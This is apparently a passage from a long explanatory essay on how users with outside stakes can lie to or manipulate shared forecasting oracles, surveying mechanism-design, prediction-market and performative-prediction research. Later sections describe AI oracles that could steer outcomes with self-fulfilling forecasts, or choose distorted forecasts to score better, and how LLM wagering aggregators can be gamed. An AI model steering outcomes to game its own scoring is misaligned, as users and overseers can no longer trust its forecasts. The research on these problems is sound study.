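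Alder would gain even more from a bigger lie. If the oracle corrected for each firm understating by 1, each would understate by 2. No honest equilibrium exists, and noise doesn't create one. With noise of variance 1, a report moves the answer by a quarter of its size instead of a third, and Alder can make up the difference with a bigger lie.

The same thing happens with private costs. Goltsman and Pavlov explain that if rivals believed each other's announcements, every firm would claim the lowest possible cost to look aggressive and get the others to produce less. So firms that would be willing to commit to sharing verified cost figures can't credibly share unverified ones just by talking. Economists have suggested making lies expensive, for example through payments between the firms.

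Goltsman and Pavlov found a way to get honest reports without payments, using a trusted mediator that tells a firm less if it lies. In their example, two firms sell at a price of 3 minus total output. Each firm has a cost per unit of either 0 or 2 and a limit on its output of, say, 0.9. A low-cost firm always produces up to the limit. A high-cost firm wants to know what its rival will do and wants it to produce less.

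Suppose each firm has a 70% chance of having low costs. If the firms announce their costs to each other, a high-cost firm expects a profit of 0.035 from honesty and 0.069 from pretending to have low costs. Now suppose they report privately to the mediator, which makes a public announcement only if both report high costs. An honest high-cost firm can still work out its rival's cost, since no announcement means the rival's cost is low. A high-cost firm that reports low costs never hears an announcement, so it has to guess its rival's cost. Its expected profit drops to 0.032, less than the 0.035 it would earn from honesty. The scheme fails if the chance of low costs is below about 63%, because the rival is then more likely to have high costs, and a lie would lead such a rival to cut back.

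An oracle could use the same principle by making the usefulness of its answer depend on the user's own report. The Sugar Institute, which Goltsman and Pavlov mention, may be a precedent. This cartel of American refiners operated from 1928 to 1936 and pooled its members' data confidentially, possibly to encourage honest reporting. But the firms in Goltsman and Pavlov's model have independent costs, whereas Alder and Birch have signals of the same demand, so the example doesn't show that the principle would work for a demand forecaster.

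The more recent *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes a contract for firms that compete on the quality of their predictive models and can pool data to improve them. Under the contract, each firm does best to state truthfully how much data it has. The analysis assumes that firms' data differ only in volume, so it doesn't cover a firm that uploads invented orders.

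### Many users with little influence each

People gain from lying to the oracle because the lie changes what others do. If no single report could change the oracle's messages to others by much, no one could gain much by lying. Differential privacy, a standard from computer science, defines this limit precisely. An algorithm satisfies it if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any given set of outputs by at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. When ε is 0.05, for example, a probability of 0.40 can rise to about 0.42 at most. Normally distributed noise gives such a guarantee only if reports must stay within fixed limits, since otherwise a large enough lie would change the output by more than the noise can hide.

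Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, applied this to a mediator that collects reports and privately suggests an action to each user. Full differential privacy would be too strict, because a useful suggestion to Alder must depend on what Alder reported. They therefore required only that Alder's report have little effect on the suggestions everyone else receives, a condition they called joint differential privacy.

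Even in a large crowd, where each person's trip hardly affects anyone else, one person's report to a mediator can redirect everyone. Kearns and colleagues show this with people choosing between the beach and the mountains, all of whom like company. A mountain-lover gets a payoff of 10 if everyone goes to the mountains and 5 if everyone goes to the beach. Suppose the mediator sends everyone wherever the minority would prefer. When mountain-lovers have a bare majority, everyone goes to the beach. Any one mountain-lover can then tip the count by opting out, so that the mediator sends everyone to the mountains and that person's payoff doubles.

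In that first paper, users could opt out but couldn't lie, because the mediator could verify what they told it. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, extended the idea to users who can lie. Suppose the mediator satisfies joint differential privacy and suggests actions that form a Nash equilibrium of the game the users reported, to within an error η, except with probability β. Then no user can gain more than

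η + *U*(ε + δ + β)

by lying, opting out or ignoring the suggestion, where *U* is the largest possible payoff. The first term covers what a user could gain by departing from the suggested action while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The privacy terms cover the gain from changing other people's behaviour, and β covers the cases where the mediator fails.

Kearns and colleagues built such a mediator for large congestion games, such as drivers choosing routes, where each driver's travel time depends on how many others choose the same roads. *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) builds one for large games in which a user's payoff depends on their own action and on totals across all users. Cournot competition has this form, so the result could cover a market with thousands of small salt suppliers.

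The guarantee improves slowly as users join. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the possible gain from misbehaving shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/4) in the congestion games and *n*^(−1/3) in Cummings and colleagues' games, where *n* is the number of users. Halving the possible gain therefore takes 16 times as many users in the congestion games and 8 times as many in Cummings and colleagues' games.

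The method fails with two users. If ε is 0.05, Alder's report can change the probability of any message to Birch by only about 5%, so Birch learns almost nothing from it. With thousands of users, these small influences can add up to an informative answer. The proofs also require that no user's action affect anyone else's payoff by much, but Alder's and Birch's actions plainly do.

These models also assume that each report describes only the user's own situation, such as where a driver wants to go. So even with many users, the theorems don't cover reports to a forecaster, which concern a fact that affects everyone. Limiting each user's influence should still reduce the gain from lying, but it wouldn't stop many users with the same outside stake from slanting their reports in the same direction.

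### Selling forecasts to rivals

So far, the operator has added noise to get more or better reports, but it may also do so to make more money. *Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) models a monopolist that sells a demand forecast to competing firms and can lower the forecast's quality at will. When the firms compete on price, the seller does best to sell its most accurate forecast to all of them. A firm that can predict its rivals' prices can set its own better, so each sale makes the forecast more valuable to the other buyers.

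When the firms compete on quantity, each sale of the forecast makes it less valuable to the other buyers, since more firms will expand at the same time. If competition is intense enough, the seller earns more by degrading the forecast, refusing to sell it to some firms, or both. In one example, the seller's signal is twice as precise as each firm's own. The seller starts to hold back when a firm's best response to a one-unit rise in average output is to cut its own output by more than three units. When the best response is a cut of five units, holding back raises the seller's profit by 6.67% compared with selling the full forecast to everyone. When it is a cut of twenty units, the gain is 120.42%. Bimpikis and colleagues also found that the seller holds back more if firms can infer the forecast from their rivals' decisions.

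If many traders in a financial market buy the same accurate forecast of a share's value, their trades push the price towards it, and others can then infer the forecast from the price without paying. This makes the forecast less valuable to the traders who bought it. Economists showed in the 1980s that the seller may therefore prefer to sell a noisier version, and can do better still by adding independent noise to each trader's copy. These independent errors cancel out across many traders, whereas an error common to all of them would move the price.

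Personalised noise, the opposite of public advice, is easy to weaken if users can compare answers. A user with ten accounts could average ten independently blurred answers and reduce the variance of the noise to a tenth.

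## Models of payment for honest reports when the reporter has a stake

An oracle that learns from its users could pay them for accuracy, so that lying costs them money. The Brier penalty in the first section still left Alder $58,000 ahead after lying. A larger penalty would have made that lie unprofitable, but Alder could then have told a smaller lie.

### A scoring rule that many users can share

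The Brier rule pays one person for one report, so an operator that used it with ten users might pay ten times for the same information. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposed a rule under which any number of people revise a single forecast, one after another. At settlement, each person receives the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the forecast they replaced. In the logarithmic version, the score is *b* × ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The liquidity parameter *b* sets how much money is at stake.

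Suppose *b* is $100 and the forecast of a strong season starts at 0.5. Alder raises it to 0.7, and Birch then lowers it to 0.6.

| | If the season is strong | If it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (0.5 to 0.7) | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Birch (0.7 to 0.6) | −$15.42 | +$28.77 |
| The operator | −$18.23 | +$22.31 |

Alder's figures are 100 × ln(0.7/0.5) and 100 × ln(0.3/0.5). The score of the middle forecast, 0.7, cancels out because Birch pays what Alder receives, so the operator's bill depends only on the first and last forecasts. If the first forecast treats all *n* possible outcomes as equally likely, the operator can't lose more than *b* × ln(*n*), however many people take part. Here the limit is $69.31.

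Someone who believes the probability is *p* and moves the forecast from *r* to *p* expects to make

*b* × [*p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))].

The bracketed term is the relative entropy of *p* and *r*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. A user who cares only about the score and will revise the forecast only once does best by moving it to *p*.

### The price of a lie

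The same formula gives the cost of lying. If the true probability and the current forecast are both 0.5 and Alder moves the forecast to 0.6, Alder gains $18.23 if the season is strong and loses $22.31 if it is weak, for an average loss of $2.04. Alder therefore profits from lying if an outside stake makes the false forecast worth more than $2.04 to it.

Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.51 costs only 2 cents, about a hundredth of the cost of moving it to 0.6, which is ten times as far. The benefit of a lie usually shrinks only in proportion to its size, so some lie is profitable however large *b* is. If Alder gained 42 cents for each percentage point, it would do best to push the forecast to about 0.6, gaining $4.20 at a cost of $2.04.

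In the road salt example, Alder gained $148,000 by lowering the forecast that Birch saw from 0.7 to 0.4. To make that lie unprofitable, the operator would need a *b* of about $805,000, and it could then lose up to $558,000 if the forecast started at 0.5. Alder still wouldn't be honest, because lowering the forecast to 0.55 would bring in $73,000 and cost $38,000.

These calculations assume that nobody revises the forecast after Alder. In the smaller example, a user who knows the right number is 0.5 can expect to make $2.04 by moving the forecast back from 0.6, the same amount Alder expects to lose. The lie therefore lasts only if no such user turns up before people act on the forecast.

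### Bluffing for a better score

A user who can revise the forecast more than once may mislead others first and profit from their mistakes later, even without an outside stake. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) found in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that the incentive to do this depends on how the users' private signals are related.

Signals often reflect an outcome that is already fixed. In one of the paper's examples, each customer sees whether their own product breaks, which is more likely if the whole batch is bad. Given the batch's quality, one customer's experience doesn't help predict another's, so the signals are conditionally independent. In other cases, independent signals help to cause the outcome, as when voters each know their own vote.

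Both cases can arise with road salt. In the first, each firm's signal is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. In the second, each of two counties independently has an even chance of placing a large order. The chance of strong demand is 0.9 if both order, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Alder knows one county's decision and Birch knows the other's. In both cases, good news raises Alder's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7. The table shows what Alder can expect to make when *b* is $100. When Alder bluffs, it responds to good news by moving the forecast to 0.3, waits for Birch, which trusts the forecast, to respond, and then corrects it.

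| Alder's strategy | Signals reflect the outcome | Signals help cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly before Birch | $8.23 | $8.23 |
| Report honestly after Birch | $6.94 | $10.17 |
| Bluff, then correct | $3.06 | $18.28 |

When the signals reflect the outcome, they overlap. Birch's report then leaves Alder with less to add, so Alder should report early. When the signals help cause the outcome, news about one county makes news about the other more valuable, so Alder gains by waiting and gains even more by bluffing.

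Chen and colleagues proved that when signals are conditionally independent, the only equilibrium is for users to report honestly and immediately. Honesty isn't an equilibrium when signals are independent, and if trading can continue forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. Some real signals fit neither description. Chen and colleagues suggest paying less for later revisions, which makes the forecast approach the fully informed one exponentially, although users may still bluff.

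Bluffing may only delay the price from becoming accurate. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, showed that for a broad class of contracts, which he calls separable, the price in every equilibrium converges to the contract's expected value given all the traders' information as the end of trading approaches. A contract that pays if two coins match isn't separable. If two traders each see one fair coin, each still thinks the chance of a match is 0.5, so the price can stay at 0.5 even though together they know the answer.

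Later work found that Ostrovsky's result is fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) showed that separability can fail after small changes in what traders know, and responded by letting traders acquire more signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found that separable contracts can also fail when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. The starting price, set by an uninformed market maker, can then affect how much information the market gathers. Even where the result holds, convergence at the close of trading comes too late for a firm that has to order its salt earlier.

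### Known and hidden stakes

If everyone knows that a user has an outside stake, the user may still be able to prove its honesty at a financial cost. Chen, Gao, Goldstein and Kash studied this in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (2011), using a model in which a trader who cares about the final price moves first and another trader moves last.

Suppose each firm's signal is right 70% of the time and Alder gains $1.50 for each percentage point drop in the final forecast. If Birch believes whatever Alder reports, an Alder with good news can pretend to have bad news by moving the forecast to 0.3. This costs Alder $33.89 but lowers the expected final forecast by about 34 points, which is worth $51.72 to it. Birch therefore can't trust a move to 0.3.

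But Birch can trust a move to 0.22, because going that low would cost an Alder with good news $52.36, more than the lie is worth. An Alder with bad news is willing to go to 0.22 instead of 0.3 because it loses only $1.73 by doing so. Birch then learns Alder's signal exactly, and the final forecast is as accurate as if Alder had no stake. There are also equilibria in which Alder reveals nothing, but the paper gives reasons to consider the informative ones more natural.

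This solution fails if Birch doesn't know whether Alder has a stake. If Alder had bad news and no stake, it would gain nothing by going below 0.3, so it would stop there. If it had good news and a large stake, it could then hide its news by stopping at 0.3 too. Chen, Gao, Goldstein and Kash found that when the stake is uncertain and large enough, no equilibrium fully reveals the first trader's information. Operators therefore have a reason to make users disclose their interests, even if the operators can't check the users' reports.

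### The least manipulation that any payment can achieve

An operator might try to reduce manipulation by changing the payments or how it uses the reports. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, calculates how much manipulation remains under the best possible design. In its model, several advisers each report a probability once, and a decision-maker uses the reports to choose, for example, how much to spend on flood defences. Some advisers may gain or lose with each dollar spent.

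A simple version shows which quantities matter. Suppose a city spends ℓ dollars times the average of *n* reports, and divides a budget β equally among the advisers, so that a misreport of size *d* costs an adviser (β/*n*) × *d*². An adviser who gains *C* dollars for each dollar spent gains *C*ℓ*d*/*n* from the misreport, so the best choice of *d* is *C*ℓ/(2β). Adding up everyone's misreports, the city's spending changes by

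ℓ² × γ/(2β*n*),

where γ is the sum of the advisers' values of *C*. Manipulation therefore grows with the total outside stake and with the sensitivity of the decision to the reports, and it falls with the budget and with the number of advisers. Sensitivity counts twice because it makes lying more attractive and also makes each lie more effective.

Wüthrich and colleagues proved that for small stakes, no payment or decision rule can guarantee much less manipulation than this, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. The only decision immune to manipulation is one that ignores the reports. Decisions with sudden jumps are especially vulnerable. If intended spending jumps at a threshold, then for any budget and any stake above zero, in some cases the result is wrong by at least a sixteenth of the jump. An operator can get close to the best achievable result by concentrating payments where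 a small change in a report would affect the decision most.

Adding advisers helps only if the total stake stays the same. If every new adviser brings an equal stake, γ grows in proportion to *n* and the benefit disappears. Opposed stakes can cancel out, but competitors' stakes may not. Alder and Birch each want the other to ship less, so both would push a shared demand forecast down.

Advisers are easier to keep honest when an outsider might bribe them than when they have a stake of their own. In one example, a city plans to spend $30 million plus $100 million times the average reported probability of an extreme weather event. A construction company earns 5% of the spending and can bribe the advisers. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, the budget for accuracy payments that guarantees honesty is $100 million with one adviser, $5 million with 20 and $1 million with 100. Complete honesty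 is possible because the company has to promise bribes in proportion to all the spending, including the $30 million the city would spend anyway. If the accuracy payments are large enough, even a small bribe costs the company more than it brings in. The guarantee would not hold if the company could base its bribes only on spending above $30 million.

The results are less encouraging for small loans. Wüthrich and colleagues lent about $80 each to 75 farmers in Uganda, 85% of whom repaid in full, and collected predictions of repayment from 32 people. They used these data to simulate a lender whose advisers might take bribes, assuming the briber's stake equaled the value of the loan. Ten honest advisers were enough for reasonable accuracy, but the lender needed about 100,000 advisers to profit from their reports. With so many advisers, each payment might be too small to motivate careful work.

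### When a manipulator can help

Hanson and Oprea reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). In their model, a manipulator wants the market price to be near some target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know how likely various targets are, so they correct for the average target and it has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulation creates mispricing that informed traders can profit from, which gives people a reason to become better informed. As a result, a more unpredictable manipulator can make the price more accurate on average.

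A lie like the earlier one could give traders a reason to check the forecast. If the forecast is 0.5 and that is the best estimate, nobody can profit by checking it. If a manipulator may have pushed it ten points up or down, someone who finds the right number can expect to make about $2.04 by correcting it. A trader who can check for $1 will do so, and may discover other things while checking.

This is consistent with the limit Wüthrich and colleagues found. They assumed that each adviser reports once, so nobody can profit by responding to a suspicious report, and they asked what a mechanism can guarantee in the worst case. Hanson and Oprea looked at average accuracy in a market where other traders can buy information and trade on it before anyone uses the price. They also assumed that traders correctly understand how manipulators tend to behave and have enough money to trade against them.

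For a shared oracle, the more realistic assumption depends on what the lie is about. If Alder lies about the weather or a county's published budget, others can check and profit by correcting the forecast, but they may have no way to learn the truth about Alder's own order book.

### Forecasts that decide what gets tried

When people use forecasts to choose an action, a reporter may lie even without an outside stake, because nobody finds out how the rejected options would have turned out. Suppose a town will use whichever of two de-icing methods has the higher forecast chance of keeping the roads open. The current forecasts are 0.3 for brine and 0.65 for sand, but a trader knows the correct probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7.

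If the trader reports honestly, the town uses sand. With *b* at $100, the trader expects only $0.56, since the forecast for sand was already nearly right. If the trader instead corrects the forecast for brine but lowers the one for sand to 0.5, the town uses brine, the worse method, and the trader expects $19.20. The trader loses nothing by lying about sand, because the town never scores that forecast.

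*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash, Ruberry and colleagues, 2011) fixes this by having the decision-maker choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide each payment by the chosen option's probability. If the town has a 1% chance of using brine, it multiplies the brine payments by 100 when it does use brine. On average, the trader then earns as much from each forecast as if the town always tried both methods, so honesty is again the best strategy.

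The town has to use the worse method now and then, which in this example lowers its average success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The payments are a bigger problem. In the rare cases when the town uses brine, the trader receives $6,931 if it works and owes $5,596 if it fails. If the town chooses at random less often, the average loss from bad decisions falls but these payments grow. The town must also be willing to use a method that everyone believes is worse, or the traders won't take the rule seriously.

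Randomisation removes only the incentive that comes from the scoring. As Wüthrich and colleagues point out, this research doesn't consider reporters who care which option wins. Randomisation also requires control over the decision, and the operator of a shared oracle can't make Birch choose its shipments at random.

### Outcomes that nobody can check

Some questions never get a verified answer, such as whether a supplier's service was good. For these, peer prediction pays people according to how well their reports fit other people's. Suppose two users, Alder and Birch, have signals that are each right 70% of the time, and an operator pays each of them $1 if their reports match. If Birch is honest, Alder's best guess about Birch's report is Alder's own signal, so honesty is an equilibrium. When both are honest, their reports match 58% of the time.

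But the two could also agree to always say "good" and collect $1 every time. The operator can remove this temptation by subtracting a penalty based on how often their answers match on unrelated questions. The penalty doesn't stop them, however, from agreeing privately on a different answer to each question. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer prediction model that handled outside stakes.

### Wagers between language models

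The reporters may themselves be AI systems with different information. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each language model submit a forecast and a wager. The combined forecast is an average weighted by the wagers. A model that wagers *w* receives

*w* × (its score − a baseline − *cw*),

where the baseline depends only on the other models' forecasts and wagers, and *c* is a constant that discourages large wagers. A model can't affect the baseline, so with a proper scoring rule it does best to report its true belief, whatever the others do. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2*c*, or zero if it expects to do worse. The operator may have to add money, but its maximum loss doesn't depend on the number of models.

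Luo and colleagues tested this with four small open models, training each to choose its wagers based on its internal state and past payouts. In one test, several copies of a medical model answered research questions, and only one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract. With eight copies, the combined answers were right 87% of the time, compared with 67% when every copy had equal weight. The wagers also identified the informed copy in a synthetic forecasting test where the evidence made the correct forecast less certain. In that test, weighting the copies by confidence did worse than equal weights because the uninformed copies were more confident.

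The proof of honesty assumes that each model's only incentive is its payout. A model with an outside stake could wager to gain influence. When the honest models agree, a small wager could be enough, because none of them expects to beat the others and so they have little reason to wager.

Suppose three honest models forecast 0.7 and wager 0.01 each, while a model working for Alder forecasts 0.4 and wagers 0.09. Alder's model has three-quarters of the weight, so the combined forecast falls to 0.475. With Brier scoring, *c* = 0.5 and payouts of $1 million per unit, this costs Alder about $12,000 on average. If Birch trusts the forecast, Alder gains about $110,000 in the salt market. If the honest models had predicted the false report, their expected scores would have been above the baseline and each would have wagered 0.045. The combined forecast would then have been 0.58, and Alder would still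 have gained about $58,000 in the market at the same cost of about $12,000.

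## Models of public forecasts that change what they predict

In most of the models so far, the forecast changed what Alder and Birch did but not the event it described. Demand for road salt did not depend on what the oracle published. But a forecast of the salt price can change that price. Suppliers who expect a high price ship more, and the extra salt brings the price down. When a forecast is performative in this way, it isn't obvious that anyone can publish a correct one.

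*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a public forecast can often be correct even though people react to it, provided the forecaster allows for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls in the same year. Suppose that when suppliers expect a price of *P* dollars per tonne, they ship enough to make the actual price 60 − 0.5*P*. With no forecast, they expect $30 and the price is $45. If the forecaster publishes $45, suppliers ship more and the price is only $37.50. But if the forecaster publishes $40, the price is 60 − 20 = $40. A forecast like this, which is still correct after people have reacted to it, is called a fixed point.

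*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sums up the argument with the equation *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published forecast, *p* is what then happens and *R* describes the reaction. A fixed point, where the outcome matches the forecast, must exist if *R* is bounded and continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump). For example, if the forecast is a probability, the resulting probability must also lie between 0 and 1, so it is at or above the forecast when the forecast is 0 and at or below it when the forecast is 1. Because *R* is continuous, the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

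Palacio-Vera mainly objects that the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the suppliers believe it and the rest go on expecting $30, the correct forecast is $42. A forecaster that expected everyone to believe it would publish $40, and the price would turn out to be $42.50. A user could therefore make the oracle's forecasts wrong without touching its data, by persuading other people to distrust it.

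Continuity can also fail. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 0.5, and distancing always prevents them. Any forecast above 0.5 leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct. Real decisions often have thresholds like this. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump when their predicted chance falls below the cutoff for extra help.

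Economists have disagreed about how common such failures are. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) argued that in most cases of self-defeating forecasts, at least one correct forecast exists in principle.

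### Steering a forecast that confirms itself

Some forecasts push the outcome towards themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, imagined a company whose profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose the profit without a forecast would be 6. An oracle that ignores its own influence announces 6, and the profit turns out to be 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If it had announced 7.8, the profit would have been 8.88. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

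This kind of feedback makes lying to the oracle more effective and cheaper. Suppose a shareholder uploads invented orders, which lead the oracle to estimate the undisturbed profit at 7. The oracle then announces the fixed point for 7, which is 12.25, and the actual profit is 11.55. The lie raises the forecast by 1.75, but the forecast is wrong by only 0.7. If the operator charges the shareholder for squared errors, the penalty is less than a sixth of what it would be for the same increase in a forecast that had no effect on the profit.

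When there are several fixed points, a user may not have to make the forecast wrong at all. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. If the AI announces probability *p*, the true probability becomes

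*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. A trader who has bet against the bank would much prefer 0.9 to 0.1. Accuracy payments wouldn't reliably stop the trader from arranging for 0.9 to be printed, since both forecasts are honest. Nobody could tell from the AI's record that anything was wrong.

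The trader may need to interfere only once. Treutlein and Hudson analysed oracles that keep adjusting their forecast to match the probability that the previous forecast produced. Such an oracle can settle on a fixed point, but which one depends on its first forecast. In the bank example, the tipping point is 0.6. A first forecast of 0.55 falls to 0.22 by the tenth revision and continues towards 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.65 rises to 0.83 and continues towards 0.9. Someone who could move the first forecast by ten percentage points, perhaps with a false report about the bank's loans, could decide whether the bank survives.

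This is mainly a danger when people imitate each other. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. In his model, a group with many hermits has a stable outcome that doesn't depend on how far people believe the forecast. If nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations become self-fulfilling, so a forecaster whom everyone believes can bring about what it predicts. Alder and Birch behave like hermits when they choose quantities, since each ships less if it expects the other to ship more.

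### When accuracy payments reward a false forecast

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that an oracle with a proper scoring rule often wouldn't choose a fixed point. Suppose that announcing probability *p* makes the true probability 0.5*p* + 0.3. The only fixed point is then 0.6. If *q* is the true probability, the expected Brier loss is the event's unpredictability, *q*(1 − *q*), plus the forecast's squared error, (*p* − *q*)².

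| Forecast | True probability | Unpredictability | Squared error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The oracle gets its best score by announcing that the event is certain, although this makes the true probability only 0.8. It loses 0.04 for inaccuracy but gains 0.08 because the event becomes easier to predict. This happens without any user lying to the oracle or paying it, but a user who understands the incentive can profit from knowing that the true probability is 0.8 while everyone else reads 1.

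Changing the scoring rule helps only in simple cases. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which another forecast scores better than the fixed point. If the reaction to the forecast is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it assigns some outcome exactly 0 probability.

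With the Brier score and two outcomes, the error in the oracle's best forecast is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times its distance from 0.5. For example, if raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by at most one point, that forecast is off by at most five points.

For questions with two outcomes, special scoring rules can make the remaining error as small as the operator likes. Unfortunately, all such rules make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, so the operator might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes and a linear reaction. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities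 was 0.100. (This is the square root of the summed squared errors across the five outcomes.)

These results assume that the oracle knows how people will react and chooses its forecast accordingly, which many AI systems may not do. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem since 2020 under the name "performative prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two targets that a system might aim for. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it brings about. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of any model once each model's effects on the data are counted. In the table, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal.

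Treutlein and Hudson argue that training on historical data favours stable forecasts, because the model's forecasts cannot change past outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways a model might start to optimise its influence anyway. For example, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever of many models scored best after deployment. The second route could matter for commercial forecasters that compete on their track records.

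### Scoring only the answers nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed to remove the incentive by never rewarding the oracle for an answer that people read. After their "counterfactual oracle" answers a question, there is a small probability that the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, it shows people the answer and gives the oracle no reward. The oracle therefore does best to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

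They tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies with undisturbed profits from 0 to 25 and the 70/60 rule described above. They trained a small neural network on the hidden answers alone. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast changes the profit. For example, a published forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. If users asked about each company equally often, even a perfectly trained oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19 on the published answers.

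This design stops the oracle from choosing among fixed points, so users can't steer that choice. But an investor who knows the 70/60 rule can work out that the profit will be 7.8 and buy shares from people who take the published 6 literally. The design also doesn't prevent false reports, because the oracle still relies on outside information about the company.

Rivals would also find it hard to follow the rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when the system hides an answer, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle foresaw this, it would forecast a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer. A single owner can wait, but if Alder and Birch share the oracle, each has a reason to consult another forecaster while the shared one is silent, in order to know more than its rival.

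### Setting two forecasters against each other

Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen under each possible decision. In Hudson's main example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast is correct for them, and the one with the best score is exactly 70%, which denies them the care. The hospital could instead request two forecasts, one assuming extra care and one assuming none. But a lone forecaster would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger of extra care, because outcomes are easier to predict for patients who don't get it.

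Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments add up to zero, and no forecaster gains from making the outcome more predictable, because that would help the others just as much. The hospital believes the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the better option. Suppose one forecaster falsely claims that 95% of these patients would die with extra care, and the other truthfully says 20%. The hospital then provides the care, and with the Brier score, the honest forecaster earns an average of (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.56 from the liar.

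Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that. Hudson also tested the method on simulated decisions with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A model with ordinary training learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all eight actions was higher and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

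The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is plausible for two copies of one model but not for forecasters with different private signals. It also assumes that they care only about their scores. The hospital's rule keeps a forecaster from blocking a good option by making it look worse, but not from getting a bad option chosen by making it look better. A forecaster with an outside stake could claim that only 19% would die without extra care. The hospital would then withhold that care, and the forecaster would lose about 0.50 in score to its honest competitor but still gain overall if its outside stake were worth more than that.

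Rivalry between the users causes a further problem. Hudson's decision-maker has one set of preferences and chooses one action, but Alder and Birch decide separately and disagree about which outcome is best.

### Conditioning on the reaction

Boeken and colleagues give a general condition under which performative effects disappear. Suppose the forecast influences the outcome only through some variable, and nothing else affects both that variable and the outcome. Then there is a single correct forecast conditional on that variable, and it doesn't depend on what the forecaster publishes. In the Covid-19 example, the correct forecast is "many cases without distancing, few with it", whatever the government decides after reading it. They also show that a forecaster that knows only which variables influence which can't be sure a correct forecast exists unless the chosen variable separates the forecast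 from the outcome in this way.

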